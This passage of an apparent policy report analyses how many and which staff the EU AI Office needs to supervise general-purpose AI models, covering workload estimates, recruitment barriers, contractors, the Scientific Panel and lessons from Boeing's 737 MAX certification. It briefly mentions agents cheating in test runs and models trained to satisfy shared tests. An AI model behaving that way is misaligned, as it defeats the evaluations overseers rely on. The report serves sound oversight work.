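The budgets are not directly comparable. Transformer compares the Office's €46.5 million with AISI's initial £100 million, but neither is an annual figure. AISI's current budget is about £264,000 for each of its 250 staff, but it may spend much of that on computing and grants. Based on the staff costs in the financial statement, the Omnibus posts should cost the EU about €101,000 a year for each temporary employee and €188,000 for each official.

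The difference in legal role matters more. AISI can choose which models to study and can publish what it finds. The Office may have to give a company access to its case file, answer a long defence and justify a fine in court, so it needs lawyers and case handlers whom AISI can do without. AISI also does a good deal of research that a regulator could use without repeating it. The comparison shows that the Office has far fewer people able to test models, but not how many it should have.

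### The sizes that others have proposed

Three targets are in circulation: 160, "over 150" and 200. Each covers a slightly different group of staff.

The figure of 160 appears to come from Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy. In May 2026 Lawfare reported that Pour Demain considered the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and had recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks. This seems to be the July 2026 letter, also described by CERNAI, that urged the Commission to use its new powers. If so, the letter repeated a figure that was at least two months old. Lawfare does not give the calculation behind the recommendation.

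AI Founders predicts that a team of 36 would act mostly on complaints and tips, and that systematic enforcement would become possible with about 80 staff. That is a plausible guess, but the paper gives no workload figures to support it.

Dagens PS reported that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. It gave this estimate directly after citing Touzet for the current figure of 35, so the estimate is probably hers too. Her organisation, SaferAI, was one of those behind the open letter, so the letter's similar figure may have the same origin and not be an independent estimate.

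Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, asked for more than 200 people in the Regulation and Compliance and AI safety units by the end of 2025. Voss mainly compared the Office with other teams. Virkkunen had promised 200 staff for enforcing the Digital Services Act, and Britain already had over 150 people working on advanced AI without a law to enforce. Voss also argued that the Office needs experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, and that most of them should work on the most advanced models. This explains why a few dozen people are too few, but not why the Office needs 200, which is just the number promised for the Digital Services Act.

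### An estimate from the tasks

Another approach is to list the tasks and add up the time they take. This illustrative estimate uses mostly assumed figures and covers 12 providers of models with systemic risk. Each year, each provider makes four major releases (new models or large retrainings), sends two updated Model Reports and makes 12 small changes. The Office spends 60 person-days on each major release (six people for two weeks), ten on reading and questioning each report, and two on a quick retest after each small change. It also has two investigations under way, each taking 600 person-days a year, or three people full time.

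| Task | Calculation | Person-days a year | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases | 12 × 4 × 60 | 2,880 | 14.4 |
| Updated Model Reports | 12 × 2 × 10 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Small changes | 12 × 12 × 2 | 288 | 1.4 |
| Investigations | 2 × 600 | 1,200 | 6.0 |
| Total | | 4,608 | 23.0 |

One full-time equivalent here is 200 working days, which allows for holidays, illness and training. If major releases and small changes both double, the total rises to 7,776 days, or about 39 full-time equivalents.

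Some evidence supports a few of the assumptions. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice expected 5 to 15 providers. Each provider adds 284 days of work a year (240 + 20 + 24), so the work would require about 13 full-time equivalents in total for 5 providers and about 27 for 15. Arab48 reports that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies. If 30 companies had models with systemic risk, the total would be about 49. It is unlikely that all of them do, since many seem to have received only questions about copyright.

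Four major releases a year per provider may be an underestimate. DeepSeek had ten documented releases in 19 months, or 6.3 a year. If all 12 providers released at that pace and every release counted as major, the total would rise from 23 to about 31. Under the Code, providers normally update the Model Report for their most capable model twice a year, but the exceptions would remove some of these updates.

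The estimate of 60 person-days for each major release is the least certain of the important figures. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skill in four days, using tests it had already built. If five people worked on it throughout, that was 20 person-days for one kind of risk. Testing for biological and similar weapons, loss of control and manipulation at the same rate would bring the figure to 80 person-days, not counting time to read the provider's own evidence. At 80 person-days a release, the total staff required would be about 28 full-time equivalents.

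The Commission was reportedly preparing to open two investigations in December 2026. Its case against X under the Digital Services Act took almost two years. If the Commission opened two cases of that length every year, it would soon have four under way at once.

| Change to the estimate | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Twice as many report updates | 24 |
| Twice as many small changes | 24 |
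| Twice as many investigations | 29 |
| Twice as many major releases, or twice the time on each | 37 |
| Twice as many providers | 40 |

The total number of staff depends mostly on how many major releases there are and how thoroughly the Office examines each one. Small changes barely affect it, as long as a quick retest takes only two days. The Office can therefore check every small change it learns of. Checking only half of them would save less than one person's time.

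### What the estimate leaves out

The 23 full-time equivalents cover work on particular models and cases, but not managers, legal advice outside investigations, or research. Building tests is a large part of the research. AISI took five months to make its Zero Energy cyber range. If six people had worked on it full time, it would have taken about 500 person-days, which is more than the estimate allows in a year for either all the report updates or all the small changes.

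Incident response is missing too, and it is hard to plan for. In the summer of 2026 the Office had to deal with the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's three cases and the DseWiki affair. It also has to read complaints, answer whistleblowers and run a separate channel for companies that build on other providers' models. According to the European Commission, the Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, and these take up engineers' time even when no formal case follows. Models without systemic risk also need some supervision, mainly on documentation and copyright.

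If all of this takes 40 per cent of staff time, leaving 60 per cent for the tasks in the estimate, the Office would need 23 / 0.6, or about 38 people, for models with systemic risk. That is the current size of the AI safety unit, though lawyers in Regulation and Compliance would do some of the investigation work. If releases and small changes doubled, the Office would need about 65 people.

Adding the Commission's estimate of 53 people for the new work on AI systems to these figures brings the total to about 91 at the present pace and 118 at double the pace. With the new posts filled, the two units would have about 110 people. That would be enough at the present pace, leaving about 19 for copyright, coordination with member states and the rest of Regulation and Compliance's existing work. At double the pace, the units would be about eight people short before doing any of that existing work.

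By the same arithmetic, the target of 160 staff would provide 19,200 days a year if they spent 60 per cent of their time on the tasks in the estimate. After report updates, small changes and investigations, 17,472 days would remain for 48 major releases, or 364 days each, about six times the assumed 60. A target of 160 therefore makes sense if the Office is to examine each major release in great depth, if the number of releases grows several times over by 2030, or if the 160 would also do much of the work the estimate leaves out. The last two are quite possible. The estimate supports substantially more than the 38 planned posts if the pace doubles, but it doesn't by itself support 160 or 200 today.

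Another 50 temporary staff, at €101,000 each, would cost about €5 million a year, which is little compared with what AISI spends. Recruiting them is harder than paying for them, because the Commission's pay and hiring procedures put off many of the specialists it wants.

### Whether headcount is the right measure

A larger staff would not have let the EU test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the EU had no access to the model. More engineers would also do little to shorten a case that is waiting for a company's lawyers. The unit could also hire people with the wrong skills. Virkkunen described the safety unit's technical staff as particularly strong in cybersecurity, which does little to help test for biological risks. The Commission's job advertisement lists ten kinds of technical specialist, including experts in AI chips, social experiments and company audits. If the unit's 38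 staff were spread evenly across the ten specialisms, each would have fewer than four people.

The Office needs a minimum number of staff to cover all the skills the work requires. The Commission lists five main kinds of systemic risk. If the Office has two specialists for each, so that one can cover when the other is ill or leaves, it needs ten people even if it supervises only one provider. It also needs engineers, a statistician and people to keep the test environments secure.

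Releases also come in bunches. The 48 major releases in the estimate average slightly less than one a week. If they fell at random, three or more would arrive in the same week three or four times a year. Examining three would take 180 person-days, about two and a half weeks' work for the 14 or so people assigned to releases. Companies tend to respond to each other's launches with their own, so the bunching is probably worse than that. A team sized for the average would fall behind when the most capable new models appeared.

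Headcount is a reasonable measure of the Office's capacity but a poor measure of its success. To show whether that capacity is sufficient, the Commission could publish how long the Office takes to examine a major model release and how many major releases it never examines. The indicators in the Omnibus financial statement are the number of AI systems under the Office's supervision and the number of companies asking to use the sandbox. These measure demand for the Office's work and would not reveal a backlog.

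Hiring support staff can also raise capacity without adding engineers. The advertisement includes operations specialists, who sort incoming messages, prepare briefings and notice missed deadlines, and paralegals, who manage case files. If each of 20 engineers spends a day a week on such tasks, giving that work to support staff frees the equivalent of four engineers.

### How much AI tools could save

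AI tools could take on much of the routine work. A language model can compare two versions of a provider's Framework, find passages in a Model Report that contradict an earlier one, or search the records of an agent's test run for signs of cheating. It can also write variations of a test question and draft summaries for a case file. The Office was already developing ordinary IT tools for case handling and reporting when the Commission wrote the Omnibus proposal, and it assigned two people to manage them.

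If such tools halved the time spent on releases, report updates and small changes, and cut the time spent on investigations by a quarter, the estimate would fall from 4,608 days to 2,604, or about 13 full-time equivalents. But providers use the same tools to develop their models. If the tools helped them double the number of releases and small changes, the Office would need about 21 full-time equivalents, nearly as many as in the original estimate. Without the tools, the same doubling would require 39.

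Some of the work is hard to automate. An official has to be able to explain in court why the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, and a summary by a language model would not be enough. Staff also have to check a sample of the language model's conclusions, including those where it found nothing wrong, because its summary won't mention a danger it missed.

Using a leading company's model to assess that company's own products would create a conflict of interest, and sending a rival's confidential Model Report to the company's servers would risk exposing trade secrets. The Office could avoid both problems by running a model with public weights on the Commission's own computers, but it would need engineers to maintain the model and test it for each task. Automation is likely to save staff time soonest in comparing documents and sorting alarms. Testing major releases makes up more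 than 60 per cent of the staffing estimate, and the time saved there depends on how far specialists can trust automated results.

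## Recruiting and keeping technical specialists

The AI Office needs people who can test advanced AI models, many of whom could earn far more at the companies it supervises. The Commission mostly hires these specialists on fixed-term contracts. It has attracted some strong candidates, but slowly, and the Office's two technical leadership posts were each vacant for well over a year.

### Officials, temporary agents and contract agents

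The Commission employs three main kinds of staff. Officials have permanent posts. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work, and contract agents add capacity where there are too few officials, according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer at the AI Office.

| | Officials | Temporary agents | Contract agents at the AI Office |
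|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | Permanent | A set period | One year at first, six years at most |
| Pay | Officials' scale | Officials' scale | A separate, lower scale |
| Usual selection | Open competition | Selection for a particular post | Database search, multiple-choice test and interview |

Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC), laying down the Staff Regulations* (2025) requires identical conditions of recruitment and career for all officials in the same function group, so the Commission can't simply create a better-paid career for officials who work on AI. The EU budget also fixes how many posts each institution has at each grade.

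Technology specialists join as contract agents in function group IV, the highest of four groups. A candidate registers in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and fills in a separate form for the AI Office. When a job comes up, the European Commission searches for the best matches and may invite them to a computer-based test, an interview or both. An invitation doesn't guarantee a job offer. A panel interviews candidates in English and possibly a second language, and those it chooses then have a medical check and serve nine months' probation.

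Candidates must be EU citizens, know one EU language thoroughly and a second satisfactorily (English counts), and pass the EPSO test. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* described the first call for technology specialists in March 2024, and these conditions have hardly changed since then. Function group IV also normally requires a diploma from at least three years of university study, which could exclude a gifted self-taught programmer.

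The Commission's call describes these jobs as contracts for "auxiliary tasks", although the specialists will run model evaluations and investigate possible breaches of the Act. The first contract lasts a year, and the Commission can renew it up to a total of six years. Contract agents in EU agencies, such as ENISA, can sometimes get indefinite contracts, but the AI Office is not an agency.

Job postings for the Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. The Commission sets each person's grade based on experience. Staff pay an EU tax but no national income tax on their salaries, and may receive allowances for living abroad and for their families.

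### The skills the work needs

Examining model changes requires engineers, statisticians, risk specialists, lawyers and case handlers. The Commission's July 2026 call covers most of these skills and others, such as forecasting.

The Commission hasn't published which of these jobs are hardest to fill. People who have trained very large models are probably the scarcest, because few organisations train such models and most of those are companies the Office supervises. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing good rules requires people who know in detail how companies train and deploy models. People who understand both biological weapons and AI are probably scarce too, since each subject takes years to learn.

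Lawyers should be easier to find than technical specialists. The Commission asks candidates for legal officer posts for two or three years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, and Brussels has many lawyers with that background.

### Why hiring is slow

Transformer reported that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few earn hundreds of millions. A salary of $1 million is more than eight times the highest in the AI Office's job postings. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales.

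Risto Uuk says that recruitment takes several months and that some candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. The 2026 call could take longer because its jobs are spread over 2027. The first successful candidates might start nearly four months after the September deadline, and the last nearly 16 months after it. Part of this delay comes from the EU's yearly budget procedure, which better recruiters could not shorten.

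**Citizenship.** Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of the most sought-after have moved to the United States. Transformer describes EU citizenship as an absolute requirement, but the Commission has said that EU rules let its institutions employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). In 2023, the Commission chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president.

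**Balance among nationalities.** Transformer also reports pressure to hire from all 27 member states. Baneth doubted that a fixed rule required this and thought an unspoken political wish more likely. The Commission's notice for a legal officer encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but reserves no posts for them. The Staff Regulations require the Commission to assign officials to posts without regard to nationality. The evidence for this obstacle is therefore weaker than for the others, though an informal preference could still delay a hiring decision.

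The jobs are in Brussels, but Pal named London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam and Barcelona as the places where European AI experts prefer to work. Although the Commission allows some teleworking, a specialist whose partner works in Paris may not want to move for a one-year contract.

An engineer might accept lower pay for a permanent job, or a short contract for a high salary, but the Office offers neither permanence nor high pay. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a wider problem, arguing that governments currently struggle to provide the deep technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents.

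### The two leadership posts

The AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran the unit in the meantime, according to tportal. Bertuzzi reported in December 2025 that the Commission had chosen Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy, to head the unit (*Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse took over in January 2026.

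Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and has worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding, but has no direct experience of AI safety. That is a weakness in someone who has to decide which technical findings to act on. But the head of a Commission unit also has to obtain budgets, clear decisions with other departments and run cases that will stand up in court, which an experienced official knows how to do. The unit has a separate technical lead, Simon Möller, who came from Google in Zurich.

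The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked for an internal candidate, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the scientific credentials, and that the Office would struggle to attract other specialists without a well-qualified leader. The Commission found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

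That external vacancy opened in November or December 2024. Kroet reported that by May 2025 the Commission had received dozens of applications but hired nobody. The post was still empty in April 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, the Commission has since appointed Abate, who studies how to check that systems with random behaviour, including autonomous ones, will work as intended. The appointment became public around the time enforcement began in August 2026, about 20 months after the external vacancy opened.

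### How Britain hired faster

Britain's AISI had about 90 technical staff within two years of its launch in 2023. The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds of hiring, in 2024.

The British government changed its usual practice in three ways. It offered technical experts about twice normal civil service pay. Farrell explains that it could do this by counting the cost as research and development under capital spending. It also greatly sped up recruitment by introducing "class approvals", a term that suggests officials approve a whole category of hires at once. Finally, AISI can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles.

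Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK's AI Security Institute, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In May 2026 the UK also made it simpler for managers elsewhere in government to request higher pay for technical roles, according to the Cabinet Office's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards “the doers not the talkers”*.

It is hard to tell which of these measures helped most. AISI also had a head start of about a year, more money and no law to enforce. It recruits in London, where Google DeepMind and many other AI employers are based, so many candidates wouldn't have to move.

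### What the Commission could copy

The British government could pay staff more after moving the cost to a different part of the budget. The same accounting method wouldn't solve the Commission's pay problem, because EU law sets its staff's pay scales whichever part of the budget the money comes from.

| Change | Is it legal now? | Rough yearly cost for 40 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Double contract agents' pay | No, it needs a change of law | About €4 million |
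| Hire them as officials or temporary agents | Yes, if the budget includes the posts | About €3.5 million |
| Offer longer contracts within the six-year limit | Apparently, under the Commission's own rules | Almost nothing |
| Let contract agents stay beyond six years | No, it needs a change of law | Little at first |
| Approve, test and interview candidates in groups | Yes | About €0.2 million |
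| Hire people from outside the EU | Yes, as exceptions; a general opening needs a change of law | Little beyond relocation and security checks |

These estimates are illustrative and use the staff costs in the AI Omnibus financial statement. Doubling the pay of 40 contract agents would add somewhat less than 40 × €101,000, or about €4 million, because the average cost of €101,000 includes more than pay. Employing the same people on the officials' scale would add 40 × (€188,000 − €101,000), or about €3.5 million, which is probably also too high because the average for officials includes senior staff. The cost of group hiring assumes two more recruiters.

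Farrell recommends that the Commission move towards permanent contracts. The quickest step would be to end the yearly renewals. The law limits the contracts to six years in total, but the Commission sets the length of each renewal in its own implementing rules. A three-year renewal after the probation period would give specialists more security and cost almost nothing. For a smaller group of experienced evaluators, the Commission could request temporary agent posts or hold a competition for permanent officials.

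The law looks unlikely to change soon. The European Commission is reviewing its whole organisation and expects final recommendations by the end of 2026. An outside group chaired by Catherine Day, a former secretary-general of the Commission, delivered its report for this review on 26 October. According to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission's civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*, the group accepted the existing Staff Regulations as its starting point but recommended improving the mix of permanent and temporary employment.

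Staff have reasons to oppose reopening the regulations, even if only to raise pay for AI specialists. The 2014 amendment brought a 5 per cent cut in the workforce and a freeze on salaries and pensions. In November 2025 the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie (2025) complained that it had only a spoken assurance that the review would not reopen the regulations.

### Whether pay is decisive

The Office can recruit some people from the leading companies even though those companies pay more. Möller left Google to join it. AISI likewise attracted Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung later became the prime minister's AI adviser while still working part-time at AISI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The AI safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, where salaries are closer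 to the Commission's.

AISI's higher pay is still far below the companies'. Even if the Commission doubled its top advertised salary of $120,000, a specialist would earn less than a quarter of a $1 million package. AISI's success suggests that many specialists will accept much less than companies pay to do public work, at least if the pay is comfortable and the work interesting.

This evidence is biased, because the public hears about people who took the jobs and seldom about those who refused. Some who accepted may also have saved enough in earlier jobs to afford a lower salary. A younger engineer with a family might not be able to take the pay cut.

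At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. They may have wanted higher pay, more freedom to do research or a more secure contract, but they chose another public body. The Office has to compete with AISI for people like them, which is much more affordable than competing with OpenAI. Pay probably matters a good deal until it reaches AISI's level. Above that, the Commission would gain more from making offers within weeks and giving longer contracts than from raising salaries modestly.

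### Moving between the Office and the companies

A specialist from a supervised company knows how it trains and tests models, and can tell when its answer to the Office leaves something out. But they may also have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to return. The Office has already hired people with ties to such companies. Apart from Möller, they include Wout Schellaert, who tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left, according to tportal.

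Under EU staff rules, the Commission must check for conflicts of interest before hiring an official, and the candidate must declare any on a form. Officials may not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, and they may not keep a financial interest that could impair it in a company under the Commission's authority. They need permission for outside work and must report a spouse's paid job. Contract agents have similar duties.

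A candidate from OpenAI might have to sell any shares in the company before working on its models, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The AI Office could instead assign the person to other providers' models, but a small team might have only one biology specialist. If that person couldn't work on OpenAI's models, the Office would need a second one, and many of the other suitable candidates would have similar ties.

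Specialists who leave pose a different risk because they may know the Office's secret test questions, its unfinished cases and rival companies' trade secrets. Their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. Under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, they must tell the institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or impose conditions. The Office should also replace any test questions a departing specialist knew.

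A strict ban on joining AI companies would strengthen these protections but make recruitment harder. Few engineers would accept a one-year contract if it might bar them from most jobs in their field for the next two years. They would more readily accept a shorter ban that covered only companies whose models or cases they had handled.

The six-year limit makes the problem worse because it forces experienced specialists to look for work elsewhere, and the supervised companies are among the most likely employers. Even if nobody left early, a team of 40 contract agents would have to replace almost seven people a year. If people stayed for three years on average, that would rise to about 13. If each newcomer needed the equivalent of six months' full-time training, the team would lose the work of more than three people a year in the first case and almost seven in the second. Longer employment would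 reduce both this loss and the number of people taking the Office's knowledge to the companies.

### The hiring round of 2026

The Commission does not appear to have published results from the July 2026 call, such as how many people applied or received offers. None of the jobs starts before 2027, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. By early December 2026, the call had therefore probably produced a list of candidates but few, if any, new staff.

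To show where candidates are being lost, the Commission could publish how many people refuse its offers, their reasons, and how long they waited.

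## Outside experts, contractors and funding

Because hiring is slow, the AI Office also has to rely on people it doesn't employ. It can consult scientists, borrow staff from other public bodies and pay contractors to build tests. Under the Code of Practice, providers have to bring in outside evaluators.

| Source of help | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Issue formal alerts, advise on methods, run evaluations if the Commission appoints its members | Its members have other jobs |
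| Joint Research Centre | Research test methods and support investigations | It recruits under the same staff rules as the Office |
| ENISA | Test hacking skills and advise on defences | It covers only cybersecurity |
| Seconded national experts | Work full time inside the Office | They return to their employers |
| Institutes abroad | Share methods and results | They choose their own priorities and may lose access to models |
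| Contractors | Build and run tests | Few are qualified, and some also work for providers |
| Providers' external evaluators | Test a model before release | The provider chooses and pays them |

### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That is the maximum allowed under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which also sets renewable two-year terms and bars members from working for an AI provider. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere. The Panel therefore gives the Office access to some British and American experts whom it would struggle to hire as staff.

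The rules also limit each European country to three members and reserve at least one place for each if a suitable candidate applies. This spreads expertise across Europe, but it could exclude a fourth French specialist in favour of somebody less experienced.

The Panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. It works as follows:

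1. A majority of the members, at least 31 of 60, votes for the alert.
2. The Panel sends it to the AI Office with its reasons.
3. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order measures. It can ask the Panel for more evidence, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
4. If the Office acts, it first informs the member states' AI Board, and three Panel members advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

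If a Panel member who studies biological weapons notices that an updated model has begun to answer dangerous questions, that member must persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom work on other subjects, to support an alert. The Panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from the provider, but 20 members must support the request and the Office can refuse it. Only the three members assigned to the task can see the documents. These conditions protect providers from careless accusations, but they make an alert a slower way to report a recent change than an informal call to an engineer at the Office.

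The rules provide for paying Panel members only for work the Office has requested. A member who prepares an alert on their own initiative apparently receives only expenses. If each member gave ten days a year, the Panel would provide 600 days, or three full-time equivalents. The Panel is valuable mostly for its members' rare knowledge and independent judgement.

The Panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026, though it could have issued one confidentially, since the rules don't explicitly require anyone to publish an alert. It had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh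 as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

### Help from other public bodies

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's scientific service, and it runs the Panel's secretariat with the AI Office. It supports investigations of online platforms through its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which received €1 million for this in 2025. JRC staff already work under the Commission's confidentiality rules. But the JRC hires under the same staff rules as the Office, so it can't easily attract specialists who have turned the Office down.

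ENISA has already tested models that the AI Office has not publicly evaluated. But ENISA negotiated its access, and a company could set conditions that stop it from sharing its results with people preparing a case. The Office should therefore settle in advance how it may use ENISA's findings, or order access itself and ask ENISA's staff to help with the tests.

National authorities can also lend staff to the Commission as seconded national experts. These experts usually remain on their employer's payroll and stay for up to four years. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act (DSA) used the equivalent of 12 full-time seconded experts in 2025, at an average cost of €132,180 each, about the same as contract agents. Secondment avoids the EU's recruitment tests, but it moves specialists between public bodies without increasing the total number of specialists. Countries with few people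 who can test AI agents may not want to lend them.

Institutes abroad save the Office work when they publish their methods and results. For example, the Office can learn from AISI's published account of its Zero Energy test without repeating all the work of building it. The Office also belongs to an international network of AI institutes that has run joint tests. But confidentiality may prevent AISI from sharing what it learns about an unreleased model. And if all the institutes used the same tests, a provider could satisfy them all by training its model for those tests.

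On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for Europe to expand its own capacity to evaluate AI. They said in a statement on the Ethics Advice Mechanism's page *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that this capacity should be independent of the companies and non-European actors that develop the systems.

### The Commission's contractors

In spring 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the value at €9 million, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety groups to bid, gave the exact figure. The tender had six lots. Five covered particular risks:

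- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

The sixth was for software and infrastructure to run tests on AI agents.

The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot, worth €1.8 million. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the group has three subcontractors. Over three years, they will hold workshops on how attacks might happen, propose risk thresholds, build tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new models and incidents. FAR.AI will also be a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*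 that it had won the work on sociotechnical risks.

If all six lots last three years, they cost about €3 million a year, which would pay for about 24 contract agents. The first lot provides €600,000 a year for six organisations, less than the cost of five contract agents. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offered £950,000 in 2024 for tests on chemistry and biology alone, according to its contract notice. The EU contract should produce useful tests, but it probably won't pay for a thorough biological evaluation of every major release.

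Contracting was no quicker than hiring. About nine months passed between the tender's opening and FAR.AI's announcement in February 2026. The Office may now be able to get help sooner if the work falls within the terms of its existing contracts.

Few organisations know enough to do this work, and most that do have other clients or interests. SecureBio had already won a contract to build similar tests for the US government (SecureBio, 2026), and Anthropic has used SecureBio's tests in its safety reports. SaferAI campaigns for the Office to use its enforcement powers early. A contractor that hopes for work from a provider may be reluctant to criticise it, while a provider facing a fine could accuse a campaigning group of bias. The Office can reduce both problems by publishing contractors' interests and having a different organisation repeat any test it wants to base a case on.

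### Evaluators chosen by providers

Under the Code, providers of models with systemic risk must have qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside their own staff. They can skip this for a "similarly safe" model, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. If the search fails, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

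Evaluators hired by a provider can often examine a model before release, when the Office's own right to test it is less certain. But the provider chooses and pays them, and controls how much time and access they get. An evaluator who reports a serious problem shortly before launch may not get the next contract. A provider could also offer such poor terms that no qualified evaluator applies.

The Office should read the evaluator's contract as well as the results. It should check when access began, whether safeguards were off, whether the provider could edit the findings and what limits there were on publication. It could also try to agree with the Code's signatories on a shared list of evaluators from which someone other than the provider would choose, though the Code doesn't require this.

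### Boeing and the limits of delegation

Aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on experts inside the company it supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its work because it can't employ every specialist needed to check an airliner. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has been able to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in this unit when the 737 MAX was under review, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45.

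Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The AI Office could likewise work from outdated information if it relied on an evaluation of a model that the provider had since retrained.

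In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. It also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of respondents to an internal Boeing survey had perceived such pressure.

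The inquiries did not generally conclude that delegation should end. A committee advising the transportation secretary judged the system basically sound in January 2020, and airliners certified under it had become much safer over several decades. Without delegation, the FAA would have needed many more engineers or far more time.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and barred company managers from interfering with their work. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA to check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain critical features. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it let Boeing issue some again only in September 2025. The EU's aviation regulator, which had largely relied on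 the FAA's approval of the MAX, carried out its own review before letting it fly again in January 2021.

The FAA had spent years correcting how it approved designs, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because of a factory fault: bolts were missing. US accident investigators mainly blamed Boeing's manufacturing, but they also criticised the FAA's oversight.

### What the Office must be able to do itself

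The AI Office depends on companies even more than the FAA did, because providers can release a model without the Office's approval. The MAX case suggests that the Office should keep five abilities in-house.

Someone at the Office must know which version of a model each evaluator tested and what the provider has changed since. This person needs to understand training and software well enough to tell when a change, such as a new tool, makes an earlier result obsolete.

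**Questioning assumptions.** Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds. A provider might likewise assume that an attacker will give up after five refusals. A test based on that assumption can be accurate and still give the wrong answer if the attacker tries 500 times.

The staffing estimate allowed 2,880 person-days a year for examining major releases. If contractors did all of this work and the Office repeated a tenth of their tests to check the results, it would need 288 person-days, or about 1.4 full-time staff. But one or two people couldn't check tests across biology, hacking and manipulation, so the Office would still need its own specialists in each main risk.

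An evaluator under pressure must be able to speak to someone at the Office who understands the complaint, without the provider present.

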